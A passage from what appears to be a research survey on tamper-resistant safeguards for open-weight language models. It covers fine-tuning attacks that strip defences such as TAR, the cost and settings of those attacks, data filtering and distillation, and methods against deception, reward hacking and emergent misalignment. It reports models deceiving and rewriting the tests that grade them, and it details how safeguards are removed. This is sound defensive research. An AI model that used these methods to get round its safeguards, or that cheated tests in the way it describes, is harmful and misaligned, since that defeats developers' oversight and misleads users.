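TAR did stop some attacks, and Qi and colleagues examined the training records to find out why. In the runs where the attack failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke down before it could relearn anything.

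The same thing can happen with a single weight. Let the loss be ½ · 25 · x², which has its minimum at x = 0 and a curvature of 25 everywhere. The gradient is 25x, so a step of gradient descent with step size η gives

new x = x − η · 25x = (1 − 25η) · x

At a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by −1.5. At 0.02, each step multiplies it by 0.5.

| Steps taken | x with step size 0.1 | x with step size 0.02 |
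|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −3.38 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.001 |

A step size of 0.1 jumps over the minimum and lands farther away each time, while 0.02 halves the distance with each step. Any step size below 2/25, or 0.08, converges, but a very small one is too slow to be practical. At 0.0001, it takes 277 steps to halve the distance. A tester who tried only 0.1 and 0.0001 would conclude that the loss was very hard to minimize, although 0.02 minimizes it almost immediately.

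The curvature of a language model's loss changes during training, so an attacker can benefit from varying the step size. When Qi and colleagues started training with smaller steps, the spike in the loss largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and they recovered most of the WMDP score every time. TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come at least partly from instability in particular training runs.

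Other results suggest that the knowledge was still in the models. Qi and colleagues recovered most of TAR's lost WMDP score by fine-tuning the model only on text from the retain set, on which TAR was designed to preserve performance, although that text was not supposed to teach the knowledge WMDP tests. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

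Rosati and colleagues later varied the learning rate more systematically, using defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the average number of fine-tuning steps before the WMDP biology score passed 60%. A dash means the average score was still below 60% after 510 steps.

| Defense | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
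| Representation rerouting | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | – | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | – | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | – | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR appeared very effective, with a score of only 31% after 510 steps. At the other rates, the TAR model needed about three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model, but its safeguards still failed within 130 steps. Representation rerouting and RepNoise added little protection at those rates.

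Gradient difference, which simulates no attacks, lasted about as long as TAR, at 223 steps, although the number varied enormously between runs. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, both methods had left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so general damage may account for some of their resistance here too. The undefended model started this test at only 48%, which suggests some of the steps in every row went into learning how to answer the questions.

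### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues showed that a result can depend heavily on the attack's settings. To address this, Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a benchmark that searches for the best attack settings for each model separately. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against nine attacks. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless text, and one perturbed the input embeddings. For each fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, the number of steps (up to 1,024) and the prompt format. The embedding attack used fixed settings because searching would have taken too much compute.

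An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A search that maximized only this score could select models that comply with everything but have lost much of their ability. Without a limit on this loss, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, fell from 59% to 18%. The main results therefore include only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its starting value.

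Even with this limit, every model's worst-case harm score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. The smallest models scored lower, mostly because their answers were poorer, but after an attack they refused about as often as larger models. Greater size gave no protection in a smaller experiment with larger models, where one type of attack produced scores of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

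TAR made the clearest difference, cutting Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following instructions, since 22% of the model's answers did not give a letter. With a grader that accepted answers in other forms, the score rose to 0.24, still far below the undefended model's.

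The TAR model also refused more often after the harmful attacks, 38% of the time compared with 10% for the undefended model. Refusals therefore explain some of the improvement in safety, though a less capable model would also get a lower harm score when it complied.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Four of the defenses left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. Their version of TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 0.10, but the average harm score still reached at least 0.70.

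Most of these tests used the settings recommended in the original papers, which might not suit every model. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for two defenses, TAR and Booster. Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the loss on harmful answers as little as possible. They tuned both defenses against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful.

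The tuning helped against the weakened attack, which was short and used little harmful data. Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In most cases, tuning also reduced the damage to general ability. But against the longer, full-strength version, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every combination of defense and settings.

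### Latent adversarial training and representation rerouting

TamperBench included models defended with LAT or representation rerouting, and neither method showed a clear benefit. After the harmful attacks, these models had refusal rates of about 9% to 13%, close to the undefended model's 10%. This is not surprising, because neither method simulates weight changes during training.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, compared the same two methods with TAR in a different way. Most evaluations test a model only before and after an attack, so they cannot distinguish a safeguard that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned each model for 500 steps, tested it every 100 steps and calculated

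resistance score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × (average accuracy on three general tests)

They then averaged this score over the whole attack. A model with 40% accuracy on WMDP and 60% on the general tests would score (1 − 0.4) × 0.6, or 0.36. Because the two parts are multiplied, a defense cannot get a high score by destroying the model's abilities.

LAT scored 0.321 and representation rerouting 0.297, compared with 0.316 for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The defended models also derived from the slightly older Llama-3-8B, so the comparison is inexact. If they were the standard versions trained to refuse harmful requests, nobody had tried to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP measures. The result is consistent with the finding from TamperBench but adds little support for it.

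TAR came last of the eleven models, with a resistance score of 0.145 or 0.161 (the paper gives both figures). Its high average on the safety part, 0.917, corresponds to an accuracy of only 8% on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The TAR model must often have given no valid answer, which would also explain its average of 0.144 on the general tests. Random guessing on four-option questions would earn a resistance score of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is higher than TAR's.

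The score does not distinguish a working safeguard from a lack of dangerous biology knowledge, so a small model can do well without any defense. Two undefended models, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3-1.7B, came first and second. Comparing each defended model with its own undefended version avoids this problem.

### Training against longer attacks

Defenders can respond to these tests by simulating stronger attacks during training. TAR runs a new attack for every update, so longer attacks soon require too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack.

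PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. The developer then updates the original weights θ several times to reduce

α · (loss on safe answers with weights θ + δ) + (1 − α) · (loss on safe answers with weights θ)

The first part trains the model to behave safely after the attack, and the second preserves its safety before the attack. After a number of updates, the old δ no longer matches the effect of an attack on the current model, so the program simulates a new attack.

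The paper also derives a limit on the error in the developer's gradient, relative to the gradient that would correctly account for the attack. When the attacker's learning rate η is small, the error is at most about

η · [M₁ · T_real + M₂ · G · (T_real − T_simulated)]

Here T_real and T_simulated are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks. M₁ and M₂ bound the curvature of the losses on harmful and safe answers, and G bounds the size of the gradients on harmful answers relative to those on safe ones. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the lengths match. The first term still grows with every step the attacker takes, so the guarantee for the developer's updates is weaker against longer attacks.

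The experiments used full fine-tuning, which many earlier defenses had not been tested against. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with harmful requests from AdvBench after attacks with three datasets.

| Attacker's data | Ordinary fine-tuning | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

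PATCHER helped a great deal against the first dataset and very little against the third. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning against all three. This is another negative result for TAR from outside its own team, but it comes from the developers of a competing method, who used a much smaller model than TAR was designed for. PATCHER also needs outside testing, with a search over the attacker's settings.

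### What a higher cost is worth

A safeguard that a determined attacker can remove may still be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases. They object to claims of security that go beyond the attacks a developer has tested. They also regard protection against accidental damage as progress in itself.

Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping motivated attackers. Slower training can help with accidents, and adding it may help a developer show that they acted responsibly. In TamperBench, the contrastive successor to representation rerouting lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks.

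The partial success against weakened attacks may matter for companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Unlike developers of open-weight models, these companies can limit the number of training steps and filter the data, which may restrict customers to the kind of attack that tuned defenses resisted.

For open-weight models, the value of these safeguards depends on how much work they add for an attacker. In the experiment by Rosati and colleagues, TAR multiplied the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needed by three to seven, but the total was still below 130 at every learning rate except the lowest. TAR's training simulated 750 attacks of 64 steps each, or 48,000 steps, hundreds of times as many as the attacker needed.

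Finding settings that work adds to the compute an attacker needs. A TamperBench search could take up to 40 runs of 1,024 steps, or about 41,000 steps in total, so a defense that forced every attacker to search from scratch would be a more serious obstacle. But one successful attacker can publish the settings or the modified model, and everyone after that has almost no work to do. A defense that stops most individuals could therefore fail to keep an unsafe version out of circulation.

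Both Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning can fail without any fine-tuning. The strength of a safeguard depends on the easiest attack that defeats it, so making fine-tuning a thousand times harder would achieve little if an easier attack still worked.

People also disagree about what the cost of removing safeguards should be compared with. Henderson and colleagues chose the cost of starting from scratch, which is a demanding standard. A lower cost might deter someone acting on impulse or with little technical skill, but it is less likely to stop a group that plans to build a biological weapon and can already pay for a laboratory. The cost also falls as computing becomes cheaper. If prices halved every two years, a cost of $10,000 would fall to $2,500 in four years, while the released weights would stay available.

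Strengthening a defense that only slows training may not be enough to keep up with attackers. In experiments with SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues found that the computation needed to defeat it grew only with the logarithm of its strength, so each tenfold increase in strength adds roughly the same amount of computation to the attack. This does not apply to a defense that removes knowledge, because faster training cannot by itself restore the missing knowledge.

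Developers could settle part of the dispute by measuring how hard their own models are to break before releasing them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that such tests cover prompts and changes to activations as well as changes to weights. Few developers seem to run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release.

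## Comparison with filtering training data and distilling into a new model

In outside tests, fairly short fine-tuning attacks overcame latent adversarial training, representation rerouting and TAR. To judge how far these methods fall short of removal, researchers need a model that never learned the subject for comparison. They have built such models by filtering the subject out of the pretraining text. They have also trained new networks to copy the outputs of an unlearned model, which comes close to the same thing because the new weights never held the original knowledge.

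### Filtering dangerous biology from pretraining

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the open research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full dataset. For the others, they first searched every document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let about half of them back into the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

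WMDP is a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. The researchers used two modified versions instead. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

The filtered models scored close to chance on the version with hidden options and showed no measurable loss on general tests. The researchers also applied representation rerouting to the unfiltered model, with and without LAT. Before any tampering, this performed about as well as filtering, slightly better on the multiple-choice version and slightly worse on the one with hidden options.

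The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the models with rerouting. The fine-tuning attack made two passes over the same 24,453 documents, a total of 305 million tokens, and the filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid rerouting, with or without LAT, but didn't change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they lacked the knowledge.

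An attack that perturbed the filtered models' activations was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores, but it didn't raise their scores when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that the attack led the models to learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If so, the same tricks may explain some of the knowledge that tampering appears to recover from other models on WMDP.

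### Combining filtering with rerouting

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Models with rerouting did badly even with the abstract, because rerouting disrupts how a model processes the subject, whether the facts come from the prompt or from training.

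Data filtering and representation rerouting complement each other. Adding rerouting to a filtered model made it resist prompts with 16 worked examples, which had partly succeeded against filtering alone, and made it more resistant to perturbed activations. It improved resistance to fine-tuning slightly at best. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the abstract, probably because the fine-tuning disabled the rerouting and the abstract then supplied the facts.

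The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

### How much fine-tuning ignorance can withstand

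An attack of ten thousand steps is long by this field's standards but inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting such text may be the real obstacle, and notes that building the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000.

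Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of reversing data filtering in models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and withheld all viral proteins and their close relatives. Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but the largest model still needed only $47 to $79 of computing, three to six times as much as the model with 650 million parameters.

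Their experiments also show why the comparison model matters. They fine-tuned a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using laboratory data on nonviral proteins only. Its average correlation with measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The filtered model had never been trained on viral proteins, so the improvement can't have come from hidden knowledge of them. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and still scored much higher.

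For language models, the advantage of filtering over unlearning varies a great deal between experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared two filters. One removed whole documents, and the other replaced only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder that the model did not learn to predict. At the largest size, replacing words and phrases made the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents made it only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

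Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained on data with phrases removed needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, but the one trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. The 1.5-fold gap is far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training models to be bad at medicine throughout pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of all tokens, and after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. The table shows how many million tokens from medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

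| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Phrase filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, suppression during pretraining made the model 20 times as resistant as document filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. So a model can be harder to teach than one that missed the material. Part of the reason may be that the filtered model still learned some medicine from the remaining text, which gradient ascent may have counteracted. The rest of the difference would come from an obstacle to learning, which makes the removal more durable without removing more knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi leave open which explanation is right. They pretrained each model only once, and even the most resistant one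 lost its resistance after training on text equal to 0.01% of its pretraining data.

The filtered model in this experiment needed only 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel, compared with the hundreds of millions used in *Deep Ignorance*. That is too little text to learn much medicine from, so the model probably learned how medical papers are written, which lowers the loss on similar papers without supplying many facts. Loss on a type of text and accuracy on factual questions are therefore very different measures of recovery, and the step counts from these experiments can't be compared directly.

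### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who already has a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues looked for an alternative. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In the English and Korean experiment described earlier, the student started from its old weights and learned to match an English-only teacher, but it still relearned Korean quickly.

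The researchers repeated this with a student that started from random weights. It also came to match the teacher almost exactly, but then learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The same happened with models that had to lose multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In each case the attacker could choose the best of ten learning rates at every point in a 500-step run. The two students had the same teacher and training text, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

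A teacher that never saw the unwanted material is available only if someone has already filtered the data. Lee and colleagues therefore used a teacher that had undergone ordinary unlearning, by gradient difference, RMU or a method that maximizes the entropy of its predictions. They trained a new student on the original mixture of text, including the Korean half, where the teacher's predictions were useless. The unlearned teachers quickly regained the lost ability under fine-tuning, but their students took much longer and in some cases relearned it at nearly the same rate as a model trained on filtered data.

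The results depended on the quality of the teacher. The weakest came from RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher got 62% of additions and subtractions right and still answered 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to have unlearned, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the entropy method. *DUET* (2026) tested a different distillation method with a teacher that gradient ascent had badly damaged, and the student inherited the damage and unlearned poorly.

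Distilling an unlearned model into a new one requires far fewer labels than filtering, which is its main advantage. The unlearning step used labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The main drawback of distilling is that training a student from scratch takes about as much compute as pretraining.

### Trading computation for removal

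To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of random weights. They call the method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student has recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept, or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

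Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but repair then took more compute. In the language experiment, relearning time and repair compute rose roughly in proportion. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, which is still far more than representation rerouting uses.

Those models had only 100 million to 300 million parameters. In a more realistic test, the researchers used UNDO to remove weapons knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25 and no noise. This multiplies every weight by 0.75, which erases nothing, because dividing by 0.75 would restore the unlearned model exactly. Any lasting removal had to come from the distillation afterwards, which the researchers' budget limited to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used to pretrain Gemma.

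Relearning was slower than after unlearning alone, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. With α raised to 0.6, the value used in the main small-scale comparisons, the model never recovered from 25% on MMLU, the level of guessing. In the small experiments, repair at that setting took 20% to 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, so this test doesn't show whether the method would work at full strength on a model of useful size.

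### What distillation leaves behind

The experiment with two students is good evidence that a model's old weights can keep something its outputs don't reveal, and that training a new model to imitate those outputs doesn't transfer it. LAT, representation rerouting and TAR all start from the old weights, so they could produce a model that gives ideal answers in every test but still relearns the unwanted behavior quickly. This inference isn't certain, because the students learned by imitating outputs, whereas rerouting acts on activations and TAR trains against simulated attacks.

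It is also unclear what the old weights kept. They may have kept Korean itself, or something less specific, such as useful vectors for Korean characters or a general readiness to handle a second language. Teaching both students a third language that neither had seen would help distinguish these possibilities.

When the teacher is an unlearned model, the student's resistance may have another cause. A teacher trained for maximum entropy has been trained to give uninformative predictions, and its student learns to do the same. An attacker then has to undo that training before teaching any Korean. The results of Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this kind of active suppression can add considerable resistance. The English-only teacher gives cleaner evidence because it is bad at Korean only from lack of training in the language.

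A third explanation, which some earlier work argued for, is that resistance depends on how far the weights have moved from the original model. A new network's weights are very far from the original's. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that a random or destructive change can also move the weights a long way and make a model look robust when it has only stopped working. It proposes measuring whether a change falls mainly on the weights that matter for the unwanted material. Destruction alone can't explain the small language and arithmetic results, because those students recovered the abilities they were meant to keep. It may explain part of the gain in the Gemma experiment, where general ability fell.

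### When there are no documents to remove

Filtering works only as well as the labels used to decide what to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in its training documents, which were meant to be in English. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, a method that tries to confine an unwanted ability to a separable part of the network during pretraining, so that the developer can leave that part out. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, but much better when only some of the data had labels.

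Other unwanted behavior may not come from any particular set of documents. Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic, and in some experiments it made them easier to jailbreak. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, while tendencies such as toxicity or compliance require no precise knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes the same distinction between whole scientific fields and simple tendencies, but adds that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics. It leaves open whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data.

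The difficulty is greatest when the training process itself rewards the behavior. If a model learns during reinforcement learning that cheating on a task earns a high score, it learns this from its own attempts and their scores, so deleting web pages beforehand would not prevent it. Building a comparison model that never learned to cheat would also be hard, since changing the rewards could change much else about the model. Distillation avoids the search for documents, but it needs a teacher that no longer shows the behavior in the outputs the student copies. A developer can check the teacher for Korean text or multiplication problems because they are easy to recognize, but has much less to check when a tendency appears only in unusual situations.

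## Applying the methods to a general disposition

Most tests of these methods involve a forbidden subject or a trigger. A disposition, such as a tendency to deceive people, cheat on tasks or seek influence, is harder to separate from other behavior because it has no distinctive vocabulary and whether an action expresses it depends on the circumstances. For example, an agent that asks for administrator access may need it for the task or may be accumulating access it doesn't need, and the wording of the request can be identical in both cases.

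A skeptic could argue that the methods will fail on such a target:

1. Each method needs examples of the bad behavior, or of the activations behind it.
2. A disposition may share its machinery with ordinary planning.
3. Training will therefore either miss the disposition, because the examples do not cover it, or damage useful abilities, because it disrupts the shared machinery.

### Examples of the behavior

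Targeted LAT, representation rerouting and TAR all depend on examples. Developers who want to block a branch of biology can collect papers on it, but to collect examples of deception they have to catch the model deceiving, and the lies they catch may differ from the ones they miss. The missed lies matter because rerouting protected Llama-3 mainly against categories of harm close to those in the data used for rerouting.

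Untargeted LAT is the clearest exception, since it needs only examples of good behavior. Casper and colleagues tested it on failures that its training data did not include. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then continued training on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations. In the image classifier, four triggers were patches pasted into the picture and four were natural features that some pictures already contained.

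LAT's advantage over adversarial training was 68% for the patches, as large as it had been against the 18 unfamiliar attacks, but only 1.5% for the natural features. In the classifier for descriptions of injuries, where each backdoor was a single mislabeled passage repeated 250 times, the advantage was 1.0%. The backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat were keywords that triggered nonsense strings. Whether LAT removed these backdoors better or worse than adversarial training depended on which of two clean datasets was used.

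These results only partly address the first premise. LAT helped most when the trigger was a patch unrelated to the rest of the picture, and very little when it was an ordinary part of the scene. A disposition is probably more like the second case. Untargeted LAT also depends on reviewers correctly identifying examples of good behavior. If they mistake a subtly deceptive transcript for an honest one, the training will reinforce the deception.

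Examples of something simpler may also be enough. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) reduced deception without training on any deceptive answers. They trained the model to have similar activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model or someone called Bob is planning a theft. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations at one layer. The idea is that a model will be less likely to mislead others if it represents them much as it represents itself.

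In the test scenario, the model wants a valuable object for itself, and a burglar asks it which of two rooms holds the object. Mistral-7B misled the burglar 73.6% of the time before training and 17.3% afterwards. The rate fell from 100% to 9.4% for a model with 27 billion parameters, and from 100% to 2.7% for one with 78 billion. Before training, asking the models to be honest made almost no difference.

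Everyday examples can also replace examples of the failure itself. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, one describing an illegitimate shortcut and the other describing the job done properly, and computed the average difference in activations between them. This "shortcut" direction almost perfectly separated programming attempts that cheated from those that didn't, with a score of 97 where 50 is chance. However, the cheating was blatant, because the models rewrote the tests that graded them.

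### Circuit breakers for agents

Zou and colleagues tested representation rerouting on an agent, using training examples of the harmful behavior. They added function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software, to both of their datasets. They then wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, including fraud, cybercrime, disinformation and harassment, and supplied the functions needed to carry them out. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could decide whether to make the call in one condition, while in the other they forced it to begin its reply with the function's name, similar to a prefilling attack.

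Rerouting made the model more robust in both conditions. When the testers forced a function call, it reduced compliance by 84% and 83% relative to the two baselines, and the model kept its score on a benchmark of ordinary function calling. Zou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that circuit breakers could also reduce power-seeking or dishonesty, perhaps with only different examples in the circuit-breaker set.

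The experiment did not test a general disposition, such as a tendency to gather influence. A person asked for every harmful action, so the harm was visible in the request, and a single function call was enough to cause it. An agent with a tendency to gather influence would choose its own actions over many steps, and each step might look reasonable alone. Zou and colleagues also limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

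### Machinery shared with planning

Cheating on a test requires understanding how the test works, and deceiving someone requires a model of what they believe. Developers want both abilities. Results from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which an agent can pursue its goals by ethical or unethical means, suggest that these abilities can come with unethical behavior. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical constraints reached their goals most often and also behaved unethically most often. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) goes further and treats instrumental goals as structural features to manage rather than failures to eliminate.

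*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from activations. It used 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks, many with faulty tests that the model could pass only by cheating. The researchers computed a "hacking" direction from passages in which the model turned to cheating and a "declining" direction from passages in which it decided not to cheat. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35. The researchers suspect that what they share reflects the pressure to complete the task and the approaching end of a stretch of reasoning.

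An edit that pushed activations one unit away from the hacking direction would therefore also push them 0.35 units away from declining. Meek and colleagues avoid this by subtracting one direction from the other. A step of one unit against the resulting direction, u, lowers the hacking component by 0.57 and raises the declining component by 0.57. They then change an activation vector h only if it passes a threshold τ along u:

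h ← h − max(0, u·h − τ) · u

This edit reduced cheating significantly without a comparable loss of ability, and directions found in programming tasks also reduced cheating in tasks written in ordinary language. The edit acts while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not remove the disposition. But it is good evidence that a disposition can be separated from planning even when the two share some mechanisms.

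Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, achieved a similar separation through training. They worked on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a large number of features, they found 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair the misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model when these features moved in the harmful direction, compared with a frozen copy of the original:

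penalty = sum over harmful features of ReLU(z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's value in the model being trained and z₀ is its value in the original model. For features that decrease with misalignment, z and z₀ are swapped. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the model's success at the narrow task fell by only 4%. All six experiments used features found with financial advice alone. The narrow task was itself to give bad advice, so the method had to separate that tendency from the closely related emergent misalignment.

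### Missed cases and damaged abilities

Even if separation is possible, training may not achieve it. The self-other method had almost no effect on Mistral-7B in a story about a treasure hunt, where the model still deceived 99.7% of the time. In a story about an escape room, its deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%. After the same training, the two larger models deceived less than 7% of the time in both stories. In all of these stories, the model is asked to mislead someone about where an object is, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of dishonesty.

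*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labeled as related to deception seldom activated when models told strategic lies, and that turning those features up or down did not stop the lying. Changing features related to the model's identity often reduced its output to repetitive loops. However, the labels were generated automatically, and the features in *BLOCK-EM* worked much better because Ustaomeroglu and Qu had tested what each one caused.

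Training against one disposition can also strengthen another. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way when irrelevant details of a prompt change. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that this training suppressed reward hacking and emergent misalignment in models that had been given these faults, but amplified sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper suggests that the training weakens brittle failures and strengthens coherent ones. It predicts that scheming, which it did not test, is a coherent failure.

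Targeted LAT can impair a model's other behavior even when the target is as familiar as refusal. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a small set of harmful prompts. Refusal of 26 kinds of jailbreak rose from 51.0% to 88.2%. MMLU hardly changed, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 87.6% to 36.8%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 62.5% to 43.1%. Such a large drop in instruction following would make the model a poor agent, and a knowledge test such as MMLU would not reveal it.

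The skeptic's conclusion is still too strong as a general claim. Mistral-7B's score for conversation stayed the same after self-other training, and the larger models lost about half a point out of 10 or less. Wu and Tang also recovered ability rather than losing it. They trained small models to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning, with permission to edit the tests, and reduced the reward for attempts whose activations pointed strongly along the shortcut direction. Their best version multiplies the reward by

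1 − α · σ(z)

whenever z, the attempt's shortcut score relative to others in its group, is above zero. With α = 2, a successful cheat that would earn 3.5 points earns about −1.6 if z is 1.

| Model and training | Cheated when it could edit the tests | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, shortcut penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% |
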